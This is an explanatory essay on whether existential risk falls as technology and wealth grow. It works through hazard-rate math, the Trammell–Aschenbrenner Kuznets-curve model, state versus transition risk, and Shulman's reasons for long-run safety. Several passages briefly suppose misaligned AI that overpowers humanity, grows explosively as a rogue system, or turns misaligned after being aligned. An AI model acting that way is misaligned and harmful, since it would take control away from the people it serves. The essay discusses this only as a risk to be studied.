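# Does catastrophe risk fall as technology and wealth grow, and is AI risk confined to a short period?

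## What it means for risk to fall over time

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's potential. Many researchers who study such catastrophes think the danger is unusually high now, mainly because of existing or possible near-future technologies such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Many of them also think the danger is temporary. They expect risk to rise while these technologies are new and fall once civilization is richer or more capable. If humanity survives the next century, or perhaps the next few, they expect it to be safe for a very long time.

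"Risk will fall" could mean that each year becomes safer than the last, or that humanity has a real chance of surviving long-term, and the first does not guarantee the second.

### Hazard rates and survival

The hazard rate is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given year or century, if none has happened before. A civilization can be destroyed only once, so its chance of being destroyed in the tenth century from now depends partly on whether it survives the first nine. The hazard rate measures only how dangerous the tenth century is for a civilization that reaches it.

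If 100 civilizations each face a constant hazard rate of 20% a century, about 80 will remain after one century, 64 after two, 51 after three, and 11 after ten. The hazard rate doesn't have to rise to destroy nearly all of them.

If the rate starts at 20% and halves every century (20%, 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), the number of survivors falls to 80, 72, 68 and 67 after the first four centuries, then hardly changes. About 65 of the 100 survive for ever. Of the 35 that perish, 20 do so in the first century and 8 in the second.

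The general rule appears in Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, an economics paper on whether faster growth endangers civilization. Write δ for the hazard rate at each moment. Cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over time, which is the area under the curve of δ, or ∫δ dt. The probability of survival is then

S = exp(−∫δ dt).

The exponential comes from compounding: in each short stretch of time dt the chance of still being alive shrinks by the fraction δ dt, and multiplying all those small shrinkages together gives the formula. In the halving example the rates add up to 0.4, and exp(−0.4) is 67%, close to the 65% above. (The two differ because a 20% chance of catastrophe over a whole century corresponds to slightly more than 0.2 of cumulative risk.)

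Long-run survival is possible only if cumulative risk is finite, because otherwise S is zero. Any constant risk above zero, however small, makes cumulative risk infinite over unlimited time. At 0.1% a century, half of all civilizations are gone after roughly 700 centuries, and the surviving share keeps falling toward zero.

Even if the risk per century falls towards zero, catastrophe can still be certain eventually. Suppose the risk falls like 1/t, from 20% in the first century to 10% in the second, 6.7% in the third and 5% in the fourth. These risks are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum has no upper limit, because 1/3 and 1/4 together exceed 1/2, as do the next four terms together, the next eight, and so on. The chance of surviving forever is therefore zero. If the risk also starts at 20% but falls like 1/t², the sum is finite and most civilizations survive.

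| Hazard rate, starting at 20% a century | Alive after 10 centuries | Alive after 1,000 centuries | Alive for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 11% | practically none | 0% |
| Falls like 1/t | 54% | 22% | 0% |
| Halves each century | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Falls like 1/t² | 72% | 70% | 70% |

The second and third rows have the same rates for the first two centuries, 20% and then 10%. Someone who lived through both centuries and knew the hazard rate exactly still could not tell from it which path civilization was on.

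Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which technology raises the hazard rate in proportion to (1+t)^k and safety measures lower it in proportion to (1+t)^−2, so the net rate follows (1+t)^(k−2). If k is below 1, cumulative risk is finite. If k is between 1 and 2, the hazard rate still falls every year, but cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of lasting survival is zero, as it is for any larger k.

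"For ever" is an idealisation, because the formula covers only man-made catastrophes and a natural one would eventually end humanity. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that puts the natural hazard rate for humanity below one in 870,000 per year, or about 0.01% a century. This is negligible compared with the figures people propose for man-made risk.

### The time of perils

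The idea that humanity is passing through a dangerous period, after which it will be safe, is older than the current worry about AI. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) traces it through two writers. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in 2011 that humanity, if it acts wisely, will survive its "most dangerous and decisive period". The astronomer Carl Sagan gave the period its name in a 1994 passage that imagines many planets on which intelligent life discovers science and quickly builds devices that can alter a world. In Sagan's account, some civilizations limit what may be done and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish.

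Neither gave much of an argument that the period would end. MacAskill notes that Parfit asserted the claim in print without argument, but offered one reason in a 2015 talk, which was that a single disaster can no longer kill everyone once people have settled other planets.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives the fullest statement in *The Precipice* (2020). He dates the start of the period to the first atomic bomb, when the threats humanity posed to itself first exceeded those from nature. His best guess for existential risk is about one in a hundred over the twentieth century and about one in six over the present one. At a constant annual rate, one in six per century would be 0.18% a year, more than a thousand times the ceiling on natural risk given above.

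These estimates are judgements, since nobody has a record of past extinctions to count. They also cover only catastrophes that would end humanity for good, not all disasters. Ord puts the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 would escalate to nuclear war with the Soviet Union at between 10 and 50 percent. That is far above his figure for the century as a whole, because such a war would probably not have ended humanity for good.

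Ord calls a risk of one in six per century unsustainable and infers that the period is unlikely to last more than a small number of centuries. This doesn't imply safety, because a risk that high would soon end the period either through people reducing it or through a catastrophe that leaves nobody to face further risk. Ord thinks humanity will probably survive, but he expects the risk to rise each century if power keeps growing faster than wisdom. In his scheme, the period should be followed by "existential security", which he described to the interviewer Andy Fitch as having avoided the current risks and set up mechanisms that give humanity's future lasting protection.

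The time of perils hypothesis says that risk is high now and will be low later, and the second claim matters more. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad splits the future into a perilous period of some number of centuries and a lower "post-peril risk" that applies from then on. The expected value of the future depends heavily on how low that later risk is. In the simplest model Thorstad considers, a permanent risk of 20% per century gives an expected future worth four centuries of human life, while a permanent risk of 0.1% gives one worth nearly a thousand.

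Estimates of risk can also fall when the risk itself has not. In *The Precipice Revisited*, written some four years after the book, Ord judged that nuclear risk had gone up and climate risk down. His climate estimate fell for two reasons. Emissions were on a lower path than the worst scenarios assumed, partly because people had acted. Climate scientists had also narrowed the likely range of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which made extreme outcomes look less likely. Unlike the change in emissions, the narrower range was a discovery that the danger had been smaller all along. A run of such discoveries would make expert estimates fall over time without anyone having become safer.

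### Wealth, capability and maturity

Arguments that the danger will pass usually appeal to progress, and "progress" covers at least three things which can come apart.

Wealth here means income per person, and capability means what a society can do, such as harness energy, detect diseases and build weapons. Capability can grow without wealth. Ord recounts that agriculture, writing and mathematics greatly increased human power over thousands of years, but the gains went into larger populations, and income per person stayed close to subsistence until about 200 years ago. Wealth can also grow without capability, at least locally, as when a small oil exporter becomes rich using machines that other countries invented. The distinction matters because the two are supposed to reduce risk in different ways. Wealth lets people give up more for safety, while capability lets them develop protections such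 as vaccines.

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the concept of existential risk, defines technological maturity as having capabilities that allow a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the maximum that could feasibly be achieved. A society could be a hundred times richer than today's and still be far from maturity. The inhabitants of a mature society might not be rich either, since that depends on how many people share the output and on what terms.

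The definition of technological maturity also doesn't include good judgement, though the word "maturity" can suggest it. Sagan complained that humans have become "powerful without becoming commensurately wise", a line Ord quotes with approval, and a technologically mature civilization could have the same fault.

### State risk and transition risk

State risks last as long as a society remains in a certain condition. For example, the United States and Russia each keep nuclear missiles ready to launch within about ten minutes, so every year brings more chances for a false alarm to start a war. Transition risks, which Bostrom calls step risks, come from making a change. The usual example is the first creation of AI systems more capable than people. If their goals turn out to conflict with human ones, the harm comes from creating them, and waiting an extra decade beforehand does not by itself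 add to the risk.

*State vs. step risk*, on the EA Forum (a discussion site of the effective altruism movement), explains that the practical difference between state risk and transition risk is how they depend on time. State risk accumulates with every year spent in the state, which is a reason to leave it quickly. The total risk of a transition does not in general depend on how long the transition takes, so there is no default reason to hurry or delay. Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. The patient has to weigh the transition risk of the operation against the state risk of leaving the condition untreated.

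A state risk keeps the hazard rate at a raised level until somebody changes the state, while a transition risk causes a spike that subsides without further action. This is a large part of why AI looks to many people like a danger that humanity meets once. But if each new technology brings its own spike, and the spikes keep coming at the same rate and height, then the average hazard rate over the centuries is flat and the first row of the table applies. A technology can also bring both kinds of risk, with a dangerous introduction followed by a dangerous condition that lasts as long as the technology does.

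### Per year, per person, per use

Whether risk is falling can depend on the denominator used to measure it. A hypothetical machine kills someone once in a million uses, and a million people use it once a year each, so it causes one death a year. Engineers then make it ten times safer, with one death in ten million uses, and five million people start using it twenty times a year each. That is 100 million uses and ten deaths a year. The risk per use has fallen by 90%, but the annual risk per user has doubled, from one in a million to two in a million, and the number of deaths per year has risen tenfold.

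Whether the worst wars have become deadlier depends on whether we count the number of people killed or the share of the world's population. The Second World War may have killed more people than any other war, but the notes to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* cite an estimate that it killed 2.6% of the people alive at the time, while the conquests of Genghis Khan killed more than 10%.

The per-person figure is of little help for an existential catastrophe, because it would affect everyone at once. The survival formula uses a rate per unit of time, but transition risks are most naturally stated per step, or per "experiment," as Trammell and Aschenbrenner call it. Converting one into the other requires knowing how many experiments happen in a century. One experiment a century at a 1% risk gives a hazard rate of 1% per century, while ten experiments at 0.5% each give almost 5%. A developer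 can therefore truthfully say that each new system is safer than the last even as the world becomes more dangerous.

### Where the positions part

Writers on the time of perils disagree about whether and why risk will fall. In the latest version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that growth makes a society willing to pay more for safety, so risk can rise and then fall as people get richer. The researcher Carl Shulman, in a comment reproduced in EA Forum's *Time of perils*, expects the rate of existential catastrophe to approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives. His reasons include that advanced technology will make people immune to biological threats and let well-behaved AI systems block dangerous ones. Thorstad disagrees with both views, arguing that the case for a lasting drop in risk is weak and that the danger may stay high.

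People disagree about whether new technology will reduce risk faster than it adds to it, and about whether AI is a single transition, one in a long series, or the start of a permanent condition that somebody has to manage. They also disagree about incentives, since a rich society buys enough safety only if its decision-makers care about harms that would fall mostly on others, many of them not yet born. Even people who agree that the hazard rate will fall may disagree about whether it will fall far enough, and soon enough, to keep cumulative risk small.

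## The view that richer societies buy more safety

The main economic reason to expect the hazard rate to fall is that safety is a luxury. Someone who earns very little gains a lot from each extra dollar and will accept some danger to get it. As they get richer, each extra dollar benefits them less, while staying alive becomes worth more to them. At some income, safety becomes the better use of the dollar. The same reasoning could explain the time of perils as a period when humanity is rich enough to build things that could destroy it, but not yet rich enough to want to pay much for protection.

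### From pollution to extinction

In 1998 the economist Nancy Stokey published a model in which a society chooses how dirty its production is. While the society is poor, it uses the dirtiest and most productive methods, so pollution rises with output. Once the value of extra consumption has fallen far enough, the society switches to cleaner methods, and pollution falls even though output keeps growing. This rise and fall in pollution is called the environmental Kuznets curve, and in Stokey's model it appears only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly as consumption grows.

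Robert Hall and Charles Jones made a related argument about health in 2007. As people get richer, a little more consumption in a given year matters less and less to them, but another year of life keeps its value, so they shift spending toward living longer. Jones extended the argument in 2016, showing that a society that values life this way may choose to grow more slowly than it could.

Stokey studied pollution that makes people somewhat worse off, and Hall and Jones studied the deaths of individuals. Aschenbrenner (2020) applied the same logic to existential catastrophe. In this model, one sector makes consumption goods and another makes safety goods, such as pollution controls and laboratory protection. The hazard rate rises with total consumption and falls with total safety output. The model uses totals rather than amounts per person because the chance that an engineered pathogen escapes,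 for example, depends on how much dangerous biotechnology exists.

If society always spends the same share of its resources on safety, the hazard rate falls only when safety goods reduce risk more strongly than consumption goods increase it. Aschenbrenner suspected that they don't, because safety efforts have grown from roughly nothing over the past century or two, and man-made risk seems to have risen anyway. If so, a fixed share would lead to disaster, but a society that moves more and more of its workers and scientists into safety as it gets richer can still bring the hazard rate down.

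In one version of the model, the hazard rate grows even with nearly everyone working on safety. This happens if each 1% of extra consumption raises risk by 0.75%, each 1% of extra safety output lowers it by a little less than 0.5%, and research has the low returns that some recent evidence suggests. Aschenbrenner called this case "surprisingly possible" but set it aside, reasoning that no choice anyone makes would matter in such a world.

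### The planner's choice

The 2024 version of the paper, which Aschenbrenner wrote with Philip Trammell, replaces the two sectors with a single choice. The *Summary* of *High risk, low reward* gives Thorstad's objection to the 2020 model, that technology plausibly drives the most worrying risks more than consumption does. In the new model, technology raises the hazard rate directly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this change answers the objection.

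Technology, written A, is the most that people could consume if they ignored safety altogether. It grows at a constant rate g. An imagined planner, who picks the best policy for society as a whole, chooses a fraction x between 0 and 1, and people consume

C = Ax.

They give up the rest for safety. Some of the sacrifice is spending, on pandemic detection for example, and some is income that people forgo because the planner has banned a profitable but dangerous way of making things. The hazard rate is

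δ = δ̄A^α x^β,

where δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall level of danger. The exponent α is the strength with which technology raises risk, and β is the strength with which restraint lowers it. In the simulation below, α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling technology doubles the hazard rate, and halving x cuts it to a quarter.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner make α positive, which means that every advance makes the world more dangerous if policy never changes. This concedes a lot to pessimists. They also require β to be greater than 1, so each further sacrifice of consumption removes less risk. With β at 2, giving up the first tenth of possible consumption removes 19% of the risk, while going from a fifth of possible consumption to a tenth removes only 3% of the original risk.

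The third condition is that β exceeds α. This means that if technology improves and people put the entire gain into safety while consuming the same amount as before, risk must fall. The condition excludes the hopeless case that Aschenbrenner found surprisingly possible. Trammell and Aschenbrenner defend it by pointing out that without it, people could avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption fall to zero, which would also destroy civilization. That is a good reason to study the case where β exceeds α, but it isn't evidence that β actually exceeds α.

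The planner doesn't have to care much about the distant future. In the simulation, the planner discounts welfare by 2% a year, so a good life a century from now counts for about 14% as much as a good life today.

### Why the hazard rate rises first

At each moment the planner compares what people gain from slightly more consumption with what they lose from slightly more danger. The gain from raising consumption by 1% is proportional to C^(1−γ), where γ, the curvature of utility, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The loss is proportional to βδv, where v is the value of civilization's expected future. Early on, people are poor and the future they stand to lose is worth relatively little, so the gain exceeds the loss even when they consume everything they can, and the planner sets x to 1. The hazard rate then grows at α times the growth rate of technology.

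Growth makes v larger, because a richer starting point allows a better future at the same level of risk. It also makes the existing technology more dangerous. Eventually the loss from a little more danger equals the gain from a little more consumption, and from then on the planner keeps them equal:

C^(1−γ) = βδv, or δ = C^(1−γ) / (βv).

If γ is above 1, the exponent on C is negative, so the hazard rate falls as people get richer. The earlier rise in the hazard rate and this later fall form the existential risk Kuznets curve.

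The model's switch from rising to falling risk is too abrupt to be realistic. Risk rises only until people first make some sacrifice for safety, and then it starts to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point this out, and note that Stokey's pollution curve has the same feature. If the first small safety measures were extremely cost-effective, safety spending and risk could rise together for a while, as they seem to have done since 1945. This change to the model would not affect what happens in the long run.

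### Why survival requires γ above 1

An extra dollar is worth C^(−γ) to someone who consumes C. At γ = 1, doubling people's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them. At γ = 1.5, doubling it cuts that value by about 65%. This small difference in γ determines whether humanity has any chance of surviving in the long run.

When γ is above 1, wealth can only improve a life up to a limit. At γ = 1.5, someone who consumes four times the level at which life is barely worth living already has half the maximum welfare that wealth can provide, and someone who consumes a hundred times that level has 90% of it. The value of the future is therefore limited too. As consumption grows, the benefit of consuming more shrinks toward zero, so a very rich planner has almost no reason to risk losing the future for it. Consumption grows exponentially, so the hazard rate falls exponentially and cumulative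 risk is finite.

At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, and the value of the future grows steadily without limit. The hazard rate then falls like 1/t, but catastrophe is still certain eventually. Below 1, the planner's desire for consumption grows as fast as the value of the future, so the planner keeps accepting the same danger forever. With γ at 0.5 and the simulation's other settings unchanged, the hazard rate settles at 0.5% a year, after which civilization lasts about 200 more years on average. In that case, growth can shorten civilization's life, because a society that stopped at a primitive and fairly safe level of technology might last much longer.

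Trammell and Aschenbrenner take 1.5 as a central estimate of γ from macroeconomics. Aschenbrenner's earlier draft cites studies of asset prices and of how much people choose to work, most of which put γ above 1. These studies observe people at modern incomes. The survival result requires γ to stay above 1 as consumption rises without limit, which no study of living people can confirm.

### The simulation

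Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the model with technology growing at 2% a year. The first year can stand for 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers became possible, which makes the 75th year roughly the present. They set technology's starting level so that a year of life is now worth about four times a year's consumption per person, close to an estimate for the United States. They chose the hazard function so that risk today is about 0.1% a year, a figure economists often borrow from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change. They also chose it so that risk peaks about 25 years from now. The date of the peak is an input, which they picked partly to make the graph clear.

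The probability of long-run survival from the present onward is about 65%. The table uses their formulas to approximate that path and compares it with the path of a civilization whose technology stops advancing today.

| Years from now | Hazard rate per year | Sacrifice for safety (share of possible consumption) | Chance of surviving this long | Same chance if technology stops today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
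| 0 | 0.11% | none | 100% | 100% |
| 25 (the peak) | 0.18% | none | 97% | 97% |
| 100 | 0.12% | 60% | 86% | 90% |
| 300 | 0.05% | 97% | 74% | 72% |
| For ever | falls toward zero | nearly all | 65% | 0% |

In the long run, the hazard rate falls each year by

g(β − α)(γ − 1) / (β + γ − 1) = 2% × (1 × 0.5) / 2.5 = 0.4%.

Falling at 0.4% a year, the hazard rate takes about 170 years to halve, so the time of perils ends very slowly. More than nine tenths of the cumulative risk from today onward comes after the peak, during this decline. By the time the hazard rate has halved, technology has multiplied what people could consume by 32, but they consume only four times as much as before.

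The speed of the decline also depends heavily on γ. The hazard rate halves about every 100 years at γ = 2, but takes more than 700 years to halve at γ = 1.1, although cumulative risk is still finite in that case.

In the simulation, people a century from now could consume more than seven times what they do today, but they consume only about three times as much and give up the rest for safety. Ord estimated that, as of 2020, the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk, or roughly a millionth of world output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly underestimates the relevant sacrifice, because it leaves out income lost to regulation and the many efforts against smaller disasters that also reduce existential risk. Even if the true figure is a thousand times larger, it is only about 0.1% of output.

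### Why going faster lowers state risk

The hazard rate in this model is a state risk. It depends on which technologies exist and how tightly policy restrains them, but not on how quickly new ones arrive. Technology passes through each level once on its way up. The risk that civilization runs at each level is the hazard rate there multiplied by the time it spends there, so cumulative risk is

∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA,

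where Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances. If a dangerous stretch has a hazard rate of 0.2% a year and takes 50 years to cross, it adds 0.1 to cumulative risk. Crossing it in 25 years adds only 0.05.

Crossing the dangerous period faster makes the hazard rate rise more steeply but also fall sooner, and the cumulative risk is smaller. People living through the rise might well conclude that speed was making things worse, since dangerous technologies would arrive sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this the "illusion of risky growth" in slides for a January 2025 conference. If cumulative risk was infinite to begin with, a temporary speed-up makes no difference to whether catastrophe occurs, because it was already certain.

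Good policy strengthens the effect. If people expect faster growth, they expect a more valuable future, so the planner will sacrifice more now to protect it, even before anyone is richer. A permanent jump in wealth affects safety policy in much the same way as making the planner more patient. Philosophers who want society to do more to protect the long-term future usually argue for patience, and in this model growth can partly substitute for it.

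A modest speed-up brings only a small benefit, though. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, technology jumps ahead overnight by ten years' worth of growth, and the chance of long-run survival rises by about 0.7 percentage points.

Aschenbrenner concludes in *The Risks of Stagnation* that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety." Stagnation is much worse than slow progress because it fixes the hazard rate at a constant level above zero, which makes catastrophe certain eventually. Going back to a safer past doesn't help either if history then repeats itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924 conditions. The hazard rate may have been far lower then, but humanity would have to go through the nuclear standoffs and dirty industrialization again, and with enough repeats, one would end in catastrophe.

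Growth that slows too much can also make catastrophe certain. If technology improves forever, but in proportion to a power of time instead of exponentially, that power must be greater than 5 under the simulation's settings for there to be any chance of avoiding catastrophe. An economy that added the same amount of potential output every year would be certain to end in catastrophe, even though it would never stop growing before then.

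All of this concerns the very long run. In the table, the civilization that stops today has better odds than the growing one for more than 250 years. A person who cares mainly about their own survival and that of their grandchildren would prefer to stop, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge in their slides that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down.

### If AI makes growth ten times faster

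Many people expect advanced AI to speed up growth. In this model, if growth is 20% a year instead of 2%, the hazard rate eventually falls by 4% a year, so it halves about every 17 years instead of every 170. It peaks within about two years instead of 25. Civilization spends a tenth as long at each level of technology, which cuts the remaining cumulative risk from about 0.43 to 0.04 or a little less and raises the chance of long-run survival from 65% to about 96%.

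This is the argument's most optimistic conclusion, and it depends on policy keeping up. The sacrifice that took a century to reach 60% of possible consumption now has to rise from zero to 60% in about ten years. After that, the share that people consume has to halve roughly every six years. Ordinary legislatures and treaties don't work that fast, so the conclusion depends much more on the planner here than in the slow version.

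The calculation also treats AI as speeding civilization up along the same path. AI might instead add new dangers or bring transition risks, which greater speed does not reliably reduce.

The latest version of the paper gives more weight to this possibility. In 2024 Trammell and Aschenbrenner asked whether faster growth raises or lowers cumulative risk, and concluded that it typically lowers it. In their December 2025 revision, they ask which growth rate minimizes cumulative risk, and conclude that it is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth increases both consumption and the chance of survival, so society doesn't have to choose between them. They also now list technological solutions alongside the Kuznets curve as ways that growth can lower risk, so the argument depends less on society's willingness to pay for safety.

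Growth can also be too fast to be safest. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, quotes an explanation of how: if running experiments faster raises the danger more than proportionally, the safest growth rate is finite, though it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. The newsletter still advises readers to outrun risk. That advice is sound only when growth is below the safest rate, and nobody knows what that rate is.

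### What the authors don't claim

The result about speed applies when all technologies, dangerous and protective, speed up together. When safety measures improve on their own timetable, as in the earlier (1+t)^k example, speeding up only the dangerous technologies can make a finite cumulative risk infinite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that speeding up vaccines while slowing down the tools for engineering pathogens may well do more good than speeding up or slowing down everything.

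In AI, safety research and capability research compete for the same computers, so a developer can advance one without the other. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company that delays developing its systems and first puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows its original development schedule, starting from the later date. Because its supply of computing power grows during the delay, it can keep to that schedule with a smaller share and leave more for safety. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. The 75% is an assumption that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 8% depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Still, the example shows how slowing one technology can reduce risk even if slowing all of them would increase it.

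Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that policy is optimal, or will be eventually. Their planner controls the whole world and gives up consumption for safety whenever the benefit justifies it. Real governments have rivals, and Shulman, responding to the 2019 draft in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that fear of defeat can push countries to pursue dangerous technology however rich they are.

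Even selfish voters may have reason to want far more safety than they get. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh, reports Jones's calculations of how much to spend on reducing existential risk from AI. Even with no weight on future generations, some versions justify spending 1% of GDP a year, and the main one justifies more than 8%. So the willingness to pay that the model relies on may already exist, at least in theory.

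Leigh argues that so little of it turns into policy partly because humanity's survival is a global public good. Each country pays the full cost of its own precautions but shares the benefit with everyone else, so each has a reason to wait for others to act. Companies keep much of the profit from more capable technology but bear only a fraction of the danger. Greater wealth raises what people would pay for safety if somebody could collect the money and spend it well, but it does not remove either problem.

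Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that slower progress would reduce cumulative risk only if policy failures were severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefit of reaching a richer and more careful society sooner. They leave open whether actual failures are that bad and call for research on the question. They also cite Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that present policy is far from optimal even for people who discount the future in the conventional way.

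They also don't argue against regulation. In their model, growth makes people safer largely because it brings severe regulation sooner. They single out the investor Marc Andreessen's 2023 manifesto in favour of faster technology, which one might read as a case for never letting x fall far below 1. A planner who followed that rule would let the hazard rate rise with technology for ever.

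## The view that AI is a danger passed through once

Another argument for falling risk is that an advanced enough civilization might have such good defences that nothing could destroy it. Unlike the argument from wealth, this one doesn't depend on what people are willing to give up for safety, so it could hold even if they were no more cautious than people are today. Those who hold this view usually expect AI to provide the most important defences, so they see the creation of advanced AI as the last great danger humanity has to get through, and one it faces only once.

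### Shulman's seven reasons

In a September 2022 comment on the EA Forum, Carl Shulman listed his reasons for expecting safety. He was responding to the essay *the discount rate is not zero*, which argued that old threats linger, new ones keep arriving, and dangerous technologies become easier to obtain. The essay estimated humanity's expected remaining lifespan at about 8,200 years.

Five of Shulman's reasons concern ways to withstand disasters. Wealth and technology would protect people against natural catastrophes, for example by letting them deflect an asteroid. Cheap detectors, barriers and sterilization would catch a new pathogen early and leave it few ways to spread. Countries that stayed out of a nuclear war could survive the nuclear winter that followed, perhaps by growing food without sunlight. Cheap local production would let survivors rebuild from a small base without a worldwide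 supply chain. Settlements in space would put some people out of reach of a disaster on Earth.

The other two reasons depend on aligned AI, meaning AI that pursues the goals people intend it to have. Aligned systems would block misaligned ones and many other threats. They would also make stable policies possible, because the same AI police could enforce a treaty against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

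The first five don't require aligned AI, although a timetable of a few centuries is more plausible if AI does much of the engineering. They also give little protection against AI. Sterilizing the air doesn't stop software, and a system that could overpower everyone on Earth could probably reach survivors on Mars. Shulman's case therefore depends almost entirely on the last two when the threat is misaligned AI.

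He adds that the world will probably keep changing until it reaches a stable situation, because unstable arrangements eventually give way to others. But extinction is stable too, and a worldwide dictatorship might be. This reasoning is therefore a reason to expect change to slow down, but showing that the world will settle somewhere good requires a separate argument.

Another participant in the discussion doubted that aligned AI could fend off misaligned AI 99.9% of the time, and thought this danger alone might carry an extinction risk of 1–5% a century. One reply was that aligned systems would have the advantage of being first. Today a rogue AI could grow explosively, because the Solar System has room for trillions of AI systems for every living person. Once aligned systems have filled that room, a newcomer would have no "free energy" to grow on and would be vastly outnumbered. The estimate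 in a further reply was that the remaining risk is around one in a million per century, leaving aside exotic possibilities such as someone switching off a simulation we live in.

If the risk were 1% a century, half of all civilizations would be gone in about 7,000 years. At one in a million a century, that would take about 70 million years. Neither rate is based on data. The argument about numbers works well against a single intruder that starts small, but it doesn't help if the trillions of trusted systems share a flaw. The original essay also raised the related possibility that AI might be aligned at first and become misaligned later.

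Shulman's argument needs only a small chance that the defences will work. Suppose someone is 99% confident that risk will stay at 1% a century for ever, which gives an expected future of 100 centuries. The remaining 1% is the chance that risk will fall to one in a million a century, which gives an expected future of a million centuries. The average is then about 10,000 centuries, nearly all of it from the unlikely case. Shulman therefore thinks that anyone who expects a short future must be more than 99% certain that humanity will never reach a safe, stable state. However, this argument is about the average, and in the example there is still a 99% chance that the risk never falls.

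### Superintelligence as the last step

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that humanity would do better to face superintelligence before other dangerous technologies, such as advanced nanotechnology. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at almost every kind of thinking. If it arrives first, it can help people handle the other technologies safely. Nanotechnology would be much less help in dealing with superintelligence.

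Suppose nanotechnology carries a 10% risk of existential catastrophe and superintelligence a 20% risk. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and its chance of doing so is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. If superintelligence comes first and then makes nanotechnology safe, the chance of survival is 80%. But if building superintelligence first means less preparation, and its risk rises from 20% to 28%, the chance of survival is 72% in either order.

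*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) restates the benefits of an aligned superintelligence, which could predict the consequences of world-scale decisions, help states avoid war, and counter new bioweapons. In this view, a world without superintelligence isn't safe and will probably get more dangerous as other powerful technologies appear.

### How speed affects transition risk

In the state-risk model, faster growth lowers cumulative risk because civilization spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. If the danger comes from making a change, speed might not help. Trammell and Aschenbrenner study this case by adding the speed of technological progress, Ȧ, to their hazard rate:

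δ = δ̄A^α Ȧ^ζ x^β.

As before, A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people keep. The new exponent ζ (zeta) measures how strongly the hazard rate responds to speed. When ζ = 0, speed has no direct effect and the model reduces to the state-risk model.

If policy stays fixed at x = 1, doubling the speed of progress multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the time spent at each level of technology. The risk at each level therefore changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1). Adding up over all levels gives cumulative risk:

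∫ δ̄A^α Ȧ^(ζ−1) dA.

When ζ is below 1, the time saved outweighs the extra danger per year, so speeding up lowers cumulative risk. When ζ is 1, the two effects cancel. When ζ is above 1, speeding up raises cumulative risk. This could happen, for example, because people have less time to learn from one experiment before starting the next.

A planner who responds to danger changes the result. When experiments come faster, each year becomes more dangerous, so the planner gives up more consumption for safety. Speeding up now lowers cumulative risk as long as ζ is below

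1 + β/(γ − 1).

With the simulation's settings of β = 2 and γ = 1.5, the threshold rises from 1 to 5. The table shows how the risk changes at each level of technology when progress briefly doubles in speed.

| ζ | Risk with fixed policy | Risk with a planner already sacrificing for safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% of what it was | 50% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 54% |
| 1 | 100% | 57% |
| 1.5 | 141% | 62% |
| 2 | 200% | 66% |

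The right-hand column applies only once the planner starts making sacrifices. Until then, the planner keeps x at 1 and the threshold stays at 1. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, this earlier period lasts another 25 years. If superintelligence arrives during that period, the more forgiving threshold doesn't apply to the transition that matters most.

Under the formula, a year of sacrifice also reduces the risk of every experiment under way that year, so two experiments need one year of sacrifice if they happen together and two if they happen one after the other. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this is reasonable for monitoring wastewater, which protects against all biological experiments at once, but not for safety equipment that every laboratory has to have. They don't offer the model as a thorough study of transition risk.

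If all the risk is transition risk, a society that stops advancing faces no further risk. Slowing down still takes it through every dangerous step, and may make each one less safe than it would have been at a faster pace.

For AI, Gan combines both kinds of risk. Slowing down adds months of danger from the models already in use and doesn't by itself reduce the danger of advancing to stronger ones, so any benefit has to come from what safety researchers learn in the extra time. In Gan's scenario, the hazard of the final model has to fall by a factor of 57 to meet a limit of roughly 1% a month. A company that put all its computing power into safety research would need around 17 months, since the hazard would halve about every three months, a rate Gan fits to forecasters' judgements.

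### Russian roulette

In Charles Jones's 2016 "Russian roulette" model, each new technology carries a chance of catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reproduce this model by setting ζ to 1 and α to −1, so that every proportional increase in technology carries the same risk, however quickly it happens.

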